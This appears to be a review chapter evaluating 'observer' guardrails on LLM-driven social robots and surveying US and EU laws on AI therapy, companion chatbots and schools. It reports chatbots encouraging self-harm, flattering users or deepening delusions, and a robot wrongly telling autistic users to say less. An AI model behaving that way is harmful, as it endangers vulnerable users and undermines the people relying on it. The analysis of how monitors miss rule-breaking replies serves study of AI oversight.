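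With each message, the models' replies became about 0.1 points wordier, more specific and less coherent, or almost a point on each measure over a typical ten-message conversation. This drift was a small part of the problem, because a model that averaged 4.55 for wordiness and rose at that rate would have started slightly above 4, still nearly three points above the volunteers. Limiting the length of each reply, without reference to the rest of the conversation, could have closed much of that gap.

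The observer that the researchers built mostly applied limits of that kind. It capped the length of a reply, counted names and descriptive words, and looked for language about helping or assisting. It also estimated how well the reply followed from the previous message. To judge tone, it combined a sentiment score for the whole reply, H, with scores for its n sentences, s₁ to sₙ, each multiplied by a weight, w:

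C = w_H × H + (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / n

The observer treated a reply as invalid if C was −0.75 or lower. The sentiment scores came from VADER, a program that relies largely on a dictionary of positive and negative words. A kind reply to someone whose mother has died may score as negative because it mentions death and sorrow.

In 50 new conversations, the observer required a new draft for only 14 of the model's 250 replies (5.6%). It let another 106 (42.4%) go out and gave the model advice for its next reply. To keep the conversation moving, the researchers allowed at most three new attempts and made the decision to require one partly random. A reply that broke a rule could therefore reach the user by chance. That risk is acceptable when the fault is wordiness, but not when the reply encourages self-harm.

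The same three volunteers took part in these conversations. On all four criteria, the model's replies were closer to the volunteers' than GPT-3.5's had been without the observer. The researchers then installed the system in Jibo, an 11-inch-tall tabletop robot. Twenty-five people talked to it with and without the observer, in random order. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with its replies without the observer, while 23 described its replies with the observer as relevant, natural or human-like. This robot had no rule for staying silent, because the participants had come to talk to it.

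Another 100 people watched videos of five participants' conversations and rated the robot on ten-point scales. With the observer, it scored 1.84 points higher for sounding like casual chat and 1.53 higher for human-likeness. But the researchers had edited the videos to even out the delays, which hid much of the observer's main drawback.

The study provides fairly good evidence that the observer improved on what GPT-3.5 produced from a one-sentence prompt. A better prompt, such as one telling the model to answer in two sentences and not to offer help, might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the researchers did not test one.

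### Practice at home for autistic adults

In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (autism spectrum disorder), Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) put a similar robot in the homes of 25 autistic adults for about a week. The robot held 2,114 short conversations with them and commented on how they had done.

The observer again checked the robot's replies for length, tone, specificity and coherence. Stricter rules banned abrupt changes of topic and emotionally intense language. The robot also had to remain a training partner rather than become a friend or an unqualified counsellor. This time, the observer required new drafts far more often.

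| Draft | Replies that reached this draft | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9,870 | 6,415 (65%) |
| Second | 6,415 | 2,072 (32%) |
| Third | 2,072 | 98 (5%) |

If the model had tried again without feedback, about 65% of the second drafts would probably have failed too. The much lower rate suggests that telling the model what was wrong helped, at least by the observer's own measures. But correcting one fault sometimes caused another. The most common problem was length in first drafts and coherence in second drafts, because the model had cut some replies too far. The system allowed at most three new drafts, and the study does not report how many of the last 98 passed.

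Another guardrail controlled when the robot could start a conversation. Users chose a daily training window of up to three hours, and outside it the robot slept or looked at the floor. During the window, software counted the people in view and checked whether any speech came from people in the room or from a device such as a television. If it detected at least two people and a live conversation, the robot stayed silent and made up the missed practice later.

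Staying silent avoided interruptions and protected users' privacy. A guest who hears a robot correcting someone's conversation skills may learn about a diagnosis that the user had kept private. Waiting does little harm when the robot can try again later, so it should stay silent when in doubt. The rule was less cautious because it required both signs before the robot stayed silent. The robot could still interrupt two people watching a film, or one person on the phone. The researchers do not report how often it skipped a conversation or interrupted at a bad time.

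Users started 34% of conversations in their first session and 64% in their last. They made eye contact in 24% of turns in the first session and 51% in the last, and all 25 users improved on both measures. Feedback in interviews was also positive. One parent reported that their daughter had begun to participate more in conversations at dinner.

These results show that people used the robot and became more active with it, but not that the training caused lasting change. The study had no control group, and a week is short enough that novelty or familiarity could explain much of the improvement. The robot also waited progressively longer for users to speak first, which gave them more time to start a conversation, but it gave them fewer explicit reminders, which should have made starting harder. Since every user had the observer, the study can't show how they would have fared without it.

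### When the rules themselves are wrong

The home study gives an example of a social rule that was too simple. The robot used the same four measures to judge the users' replies. Over time, the users' average turn grew from 4.4 seconds to 5.3, and many went into more detail, which Ramnauth and colleagues interpret as growing ease and interest. The observer counted much of this as rule-breaking, and the robot told users to be more concise in 27% of sessions and less specific in 37%. The robot could therefore tell an autistic adult who had just started to talk more freely that they were saying too much.

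The limit on specific details was also based only on messages that three volunteers wrote to chatbots in the 2024 study. That is very little evidence about how people make small talk, and even less about how autistic adults should make it. All the home users lived in one country, and what counts as too much detail varies between cultures.

A rule can also miss the cause of a problem. When one user mentioned feeding a cat called Cheddar, the robot began asking about cheeses. Either telling the user to avoid specific names or having the robot ask who Cheddar is would prevent the misunderstanding. The second approach seems fairer because it leaves the work to the robot.

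In 12% of sessions, the robot advised users to be more positive. But some users talked about bullying at work or the death of a relative, and cheerfulness would be a poor goal for those conversations. The system emailed the researchers if a camera or microphone failed, but neither paper describes a similar alert for a user in distress.

The designers could have caught some of these problems by consulting autistic people about the rules as well as the robot. They had surveyed 50 autistic adults beforehand, of whom 78% wanted to get better at balanced conversation, 70% at managing anxiety and 54% at starting conversations. The robot reminded users to make eye contact, although that was not among the five groups of skills the researchers identified from the answers.

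### Calming rooms in a primary school

The third robot worked for a month in a public school for children from kindergarten to fifth grade, including some with individualized education programs. When a child became overwhelmed in class, staff could take them to a quiet room, where the robot offered breathing exercises, small talk, drawing, storytelling or an activity about noticing their surroundings. The robot was meant to help children recover and return to class sooner, so a longer conversation was not a sign of success.

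The system had two levels of observer. Each activity had an observer with its own rules. For example, a breathing exercise needs a slow pace, while a drawing activity needs encouragement without instruction. A higher-level observer decided whether to start, stop or change the activity, based on signs such as long silences, repeated refusals, rapid changes of topic or fixation on one subject. When something went wrong, developers could ask whether the robot had chosen the wrong activity or carried out the right one badly.

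The robot stopped prompting a child who repeatedly refused to answer, and could drop small talk if talking wasn't helping. Developers usually train language models to do almost the opposite. A detailed, helpful answer can be too much for a child in a panic, who may need fewer questions, shorter sentences or no speech. As a child becomes more upset, the range of acceptable replies can also shrink within seconds.

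When a child was stuck on one upsetting subject, the robot sometimes had to interrupt and suggest something else because staying silent was less safe. A simple rule against interrupting would have prevented this. The robot also had to distinguish a child who was quietly drawing from one who was too upset to speak. Either child might be silent for a long time, so the observer needed other signs, which a member of staff might have noticed sooner.

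The researchers wrote most of this robot's content as templates, so the observer mainly controlled timing. The templates made the robot's words much safer, but they also made the deployment a weaker test of whether an observer can control a language model that writes freely. An earlier account, Ramnauth's *Designing, Developing, & Deploying Social Robots for Therapy* (2025), had a different emphasis and listed the school robot among the first uses of foundation models for "unscripted, improvised therapy".

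Ramnauth's doctoral dissertation, *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (2025), covers how long children stayed in the room, how long they used the robot, how long they took to calm down, what they did there and how staff rated the system. These measures suit the aim of a quick return to class. But a child might leave early because they feel better or because they dislike the robot, so the length of a visit has to be interpreted alongside the staff's accounts. None of these measures separates the observer's effect from that of the activities, the room or the adult who brought the child. That would require a comparison with children who had the same robot and activities but simpler controls.

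### How far an observer can guarantee safety

In her 2025 statement, Ramnauth wrote that the Grounded Observer "enabled behavioral guarantees" in several deployments. In the more careful 2026 paper, Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that the framework provides no absolute guarantee, because it depends on imperfect estimates of what is happening. They also agree with the criticism that the three cases don't prove the observer better than other methods. They reasonably present the cases as evidence that such a system can be built and can run with real users.

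An observer can enforce rules only on what it detects, so even a perfectly written rule can't help much if the system mishears the sentence it applies to. In the home study, the speech recognition software sometimes misheard users with unusual pauses or intonation, or did not register their speech at all. The gaze software confused users with faces on television or in mirrors, so the robot sometimes looked away from the person it was talking to. Developers had trained both programs largely on data from people who are not autistic.

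Missed errors matter most when the language model often breaks the rules. Suppose that a fraction b of its drafts break a rule, and that the observer misses a fraction m of those but never rejects a good draft. If the system keeps trying until a draft passes, the share of released replies that break the rule is:

(b × m) / (b × m + 1 − b)

If 65% of drafts break a rule, which is the share the observer first rejected in the home study, and the observer misses a tenth of those, about 16% of released replies still break one. If only 5% of drafts break a rule and the observer misses the same fraction, about 0.5% of released replies do. Even then, assuming errors are independent, about 23% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 92% without the observer. The observer would therefore be very useful, but it would not come close to guaranteeing a conversation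 without bad replies.

Ramnauth and colleagues argue that stronger language models increase the need for runtime guardrails because they can do more things that need limits. That is plausible for a robot that gains new abilities, but for a fixed rule about conversation, the same observer is more reliable with a model that breaks the rule less often. All three deployments used models older than GPT-4o, so they don't show how much correction a current model would need.

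A prewritten fallback sentence gives the most control over what the robot says, because a person can approve it in advance. The 2026 paper recommends a library of fallbacks for different situations, but the 2024 and 2025 studies describe only repeated attempts by the language model. An approved sentence can still be wrong for the moment. For example, "Let's take a deep breath" may help an anxious child at first but infuriate them by the fourth time.

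Checking also delays replies. In the home study, the model wrote an average of 1.87 drafts for each reply. If writing and checking a draft took 1.5 seconds, 65% of replies would take at least 3 seconds and 21% at least 4.5. The observer has to check the whole reply first, so the robot can't start speaking while the model is still writing.

In the in-person small-talk test, all six participants who commented on delays with the observer found them human-like or thoughtful, while the five who mentioned delays without it found them awkward or slow. Better replies may have made people more patient, but these numbers are very small. A pause in small talk is also different from a pause after a child has asked for help. Ramnauth and colleagues warn that a late reply can seem dismissive during a crisis, even if its words are appropriate.

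### Looking several turns ahead

The observers in these studies judged proposed replies using the conversation so far. Ramnauth and colleagues suggest three extensions but have not built them into the deployed systems.

The first would adjust the tolerance during a conversation. A tutoring system could keep a running score of how negative its recent replies had been, nₜ, and calculate how far it was from the highest acceptable level:

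mₜ = nₘₐₓ − nₜ

With a large margin, the tutor could tell a pupil that an answer is wrong. As the margin shrank, the observer would require gentler corrections and eventually some encouragement. This would address drift more directly than checking each reply against a fixed limit, and it would need little extra computing. The method would still depend on a sensible score, since a pupil may find constant praise for wrong answers more discouraging than a plain correction.

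Another proposal is to use several specialised observers and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When they disagree, the robot could ask a question or say that it doesn't know. This would work best if the observers did not all rely on the same transcript.

The most ambitious extension would reject a reply based on how the conversation might continue. In the paper's example, someone tells a mental health chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. The chatbot drafts a sympathetic and not openly harmful reply that suggests resting and returning to the subject tomorrow. Before sending it, the system would use a language model to simulate how the user might answer. If many of the simulated conversations led to an immediate suicide threat, the observer would reject the draft and start a crisis procedure.

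This could require a lot of computing. If a draft led to a dangerous outcome 10% of the time, the system would need 29 simulated conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%

With three drafts and six further messages in each simulation, the model would write 522 messages before the robot spoke. The model could run the simulations at the same time, but it would still have to write the six messages in each one after another.

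The forecasts would also depend on a realistic simulated user, and an upset six-year-old is probably even harder to simulate than a distressed adult. Poor forecasts could make the system reject good replies or miss dangerous ones. Before letting the forecasts control a live system, researchers could test them on recorded conversations by comparing the predicted next messages with what people wrote.

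In the paper's example, a rule requiring the chatbot to ask directly about suicide whenever someone talks about disappearing would reject the same draft without looking ahead. Looking ahead would be more useful against harm that builds up over a conversation, such as turning a user against their family.

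## Laws on AI in therapy, schools and disability support

The researchers who built these robots chose the rules themselves and could change them at any time. Companies can do the same with most guardrails in their products, so some governments have begun to require them. American states have focused on therapy and on children's use of chatbots, and the European Union has set rules for AI in schools. Disabled people still depend mostly on laws older than generative AI.

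### A ban in Illinois and conditions in Utah

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois General Assembly lists the law's effective date as August 1, 2025.

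Licensed therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process insurance claims and keep therapy notes, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the therapist must explain its purpose in writing and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. AI may not make therapeutic decisions alone, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states".

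The ban on detecting mental states could backfire. Read literally, it might stop an Illinois therapist from using Cerebral's detector, which finds signs of suicidal thinking in what patients write and helped staff respond to crisis messages within minutes instead of hours.

The law probably also bans supervised chatbots such as Therabot, which sent its replies before staff checked them. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt genuine clinical research. Without that exemption, researchers in Illinois may be unable to run the trials that could show whether the ban is justified.

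The law doesn't mention general chatbots such as ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether it covers them. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with panic attacks is arguably receiving a service to improve their mental health. But the law defines therapeutic communication as happening in "a clinical or professional setting", and it exempts public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. So the law probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't market as a therapist, even if many people use it as one.

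Nevada has a similar ban. A 2025 law forbids AI systems from providing mental healthcare or claiming that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board.

Utah allows therapy chatbots under certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, apply to generative chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations and that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. Because this test depends partly on how people see a product, the law may cover general chatbots more easily than the Illinois law does. The chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they first use it, when they return after a week away, and whenever they ask. Companies may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising. The maximum fine is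 $2,500 per violation.

Utah also gives companies a reason to test their chatbots. A company accused of unlawful or unprofessional practice can defend itself by showing that it filed a safety policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development and how the chatbot is tested, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would.

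No therapy chatbot trial described so far was large enough to prove that. In practice, officials and courts can judge only whether a company's procedures are reasonable. Companies also don't have to file policy revisions, so the state could have an outdated policy for a chatbot that has changed as much as Tessa did.

Utah first tried this approach on a small scale. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the state made an agreement covering a mental health chatbot for students, under a programme for testing new products and rules, and the experience helped shape the law. Since trials suggest a small benefit for depression, conditional permission seems better than a complete ban, provided somebody checks whether companies follow their policies.

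The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a therapy product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. It generally leaves apps alone if they claim only to support general wellness. A company can therefore avoid FDA review by making weaker claims, even if its app would give a depressed user the same replies. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its digital health advisers met to discuss the technology in November 2025.

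### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, Pluribus News reported in 2025. The state's first such law, in force since November 5, 2025, requires the chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are talking to AI, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

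California followed with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts simple voice assistants and bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. CalMatters (2025) reported that the law applies to ChatGPT.

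Under SB 243, companies must disclose that their chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They may not offer it without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

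From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number alone is a poor measure of safety. The example detector above would produce 11,335 referrals per million users, 1,350 of them for real crises. A worse detector that caught only 750 crises but raised more false alarms could produce the same total. California would learn more if companies also had clinicians read a random sample of conversations and reported how many crises the system had missed.

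### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) describes the rejected bill as a ban on offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of harmful behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Few generative chatbots could pass that test, because developers can make such replies rare but can't rule them out.

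In January 2026, a proposed ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), relied instead on parental alerts, published safety policies and independent audits. OpenAI and Common Sense Media later halted the measure, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and legislators built on its framework.

The resulting Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. Most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

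Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company will have to assess its risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. This addresses safety gains that disappear in the next model. But the company is the first to judge what is reasonable. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it did worse in tests of long conversations about self-harm.

Under California's rule on alerting parents, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of two things: notify a linked parent, unless that could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows of serious self-harm linked to the child's conversations. The rule is more flexible than news reports suggest. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and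 banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The flexibility is sensible, given the harm that a mistaken alert can do.

By default, children will be able to use a company's companion chatbots for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. By default, the chatbot also must not carry memories between conversations, but users aged 16 or 17 can reopen an old conversation. A 17-year-old could therefore continue the same conversation for weeks in one-hour sessions, building up the kind of long history that made replies worse in DelusionEval.

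In California, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, praising the child excessively or encouraging emotional reliance. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent it from diagnosing or treating a child's mental health, unless the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device for that purpose. The state therefore allows generative AI therapy under looser rules for adults than for children.

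Large companies need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032 but still have the other duties. The exemption spares small developers a large expense, but it probably covers many of the companion apps that teenagers use for romantic roleplay.

The law may also leave minors with fewer protections for six months. It deletes SB 243's special protections for them, including the break reminders. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, and most of the replacements begin six months after that.

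### New York's twelve banned features

New York's second law regulates how a chatbot may talk to a minor. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, which includes general chatbots, but it exempts some narrow tools.

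The law lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors. Some are dangerous, such as promoting suicide or encouraging secrecy. Others are common in ordinary conversation, such as presenting personal opinions, flattering the user, or asking about the user's emotions except in direct response to a prompt. Asking about suicide after a worrying message would probably count as a direct response. But a cautious company might have the chatbot show a helpline number instead, and K-Bench found that models already do worst at exploring risk.

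A chatbot also must not use information about a minor's health or personal life from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. This limits the intimacy that a long memory can create, but it could also weaken safety features such as ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which seem to depend on a teenager's history. California's limits on memory exempt information needed for a child's safety, but New York's text has no such exception. A disabled teenager in New York may also have to explain their needs again in every session.

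Companies must check users' ages before offering any of the banned features. Until the state issues detailed rules, companies can rely on a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. This should help with one failure in ChatGPT for Teens, where accounts stayed on adult settings after testers wrote that they were 13.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that parts of the law are broadly worded or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a regulator would have to read an essay to tell whether a chatbot's praise for it was useful feedback or sycophancy.

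### Rules for schools

Legislators wrote these state laws mainly with AI companions in mind, so it is unclear how they apply to AI tutors. Adam's Law exempts chatbots that colleges offer only for education, but does not exempt those offered by schools with younger pupils. The law would cover such a school's AI maths tutor only if the tutor counts as a companion.

New York's law forbids chatbots from implying that they have authority over a minor or a professional relationship with them, which could affect an AI tutor that acts like a teacher. Tools for research or technical assistance are exempt if they can't respond on other topics. A maths tutor might qualify, but it then couldn't respond properly to a pupil who mentioned self-harm.

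Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. A school may not use cameras to detect which pupils look bored, but an AI tutor may still infer frustration from what a pupil types. A calming robot that judged a child's distress from their face would need to qualify for the medical or safety exception.

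The Act classifies systems as high-risk if they decide admissions, grade students, assign them to a level or watch for cheating. A tutor that only answers questions probably isn't high-risk, but one that assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning may be. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

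England's Department for Education has non-statutory product safety standards to guide schools and suppliers on generative AI. Under these standards, filters should keep working throughout a conversation, and products should alert school staff to possible risks to a pupil. The 2026 version also covers pupils' cognitive and emotional development. None of the American state laws described here addresses the main danger in the tutoring trials, that students learn less because AI does their work.

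### Disability law and its gaps

The EU also bans AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, whether or not the developer intended this. In principle, a chatbot that deepened a psychotic user's delusions could fall under the ban, but a regulator would have to show that it exploited the illness and did not simply fail to recognise it. An AI that misread a medicine label would not be covered, even if the result was serious.

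Discrimination law still applies when an organisation uses AI. An American school must give a disabled pupil a suitable education whether or not software drafted the pupil's plan. Adam's Law also lists unlawful discrimination among the harms to children that companies must assess. Discrimination by an AI is hard to prove, because a person who receives one overcautious answer has nothing to compare it with.

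Accessibility laws, such as the Americans with Disabilities Act and the European Accessibility Act, deal mostly with whether disabled people can use a service, rather than whether the information it gives them is correct. For example, an app that works with a screen reader can still give the wrong medication dose.

None of the laws described here sets an accuracy standard for image descriptions or requires care records to link to the recordings they are based on. Illinois's rule on written consent would be useful for AI notes in social care, but it covers only therapy. Adults with delusions have little specific protection in the United States, because California's and New York's rules on flattery and emotional reliance are for minors.

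### The dispute over a duty of care

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out. The advocacy group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors and publish test results. A general duty could cover new kinds of harm without a new law for each one. An earlier version of Adam's Law included a duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" and allowed punitive damages, but legislators removed both, according to the bill history from CalMatters (2026).

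Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that required risk assessments and a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to find and fix the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens. That is doubtful, because OpenAI had already tested its models on teenage self-harm and had checked for forbidden content, not missing referrals. A duty of care would help much more if outsiders could challenge a company's choice of tests.

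Critics worry about conflicting state laws and lost access. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that differing state laws would complicate compliance while doing little to protect children, and that bans and age checks would cut young people off from useful tools. The different memory rules in California and New York show that the concern about conflicting laws is real. Companies could apply the strictest rule everywhere, but users in other states would then lose features that their own legislators allowed.

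Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supports some regulation, including better parental controls, rules for children's conversations about suicide, and a setting on each device that identifies child users to apps. The main disagreement is over age checks for everyone, time limits, and treating sycophancy as a cause of harm. The evidence on delusions supports limits on sycophancy better than limits on time, but sycophancy is hard to police because untrained raters often overlook it.

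Companies have also tried to shape the laws. Technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against AI bills in the first half of California's 2025 session, according to an advocacy group cited in AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI chatbots*. ArcaMax reported that Common Sense Media and another children's group withdrew their support for SB 243 over "industry-friendly exemptions", and that the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

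The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill that became Adam's Law, according to a June analysis by the California Legislature (2026), but OpenAI supported the final law. OpenAI could have reason to support even a strong law, because it already had parental controls and age prediction, so complying may cost it less than a rival that has neither.

### Enforcement so far

The table shows when each law takes effect and the largest penalty for a first violation.

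| Law | Main duties begin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, therapy chatbots | May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Private damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, banned features | January 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |
| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional |

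Adam's Law counts each affected child when setting penalties, so if a company negligently left a crisis protocol broken for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Families can also sue, but they must show serious distress to recover damages for emotional harm, and the law does not guarantee them a minimum amount as SB 243 does.

It is too early to measure whether the newest laws make children safer. In the largest recent case, eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under general consumer protection laws rather than the new ones, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. General laws let states act without waiting for chatbot rules, but a court has to decide what the company should have done after the harm has happened.

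Penalties also work less well against a company that has run out of money. Character.AI, which faced claims that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects Character.AI's technology to remain in use under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million. A requirement to test products before release would still apply to whoever puts that technology into a new one.
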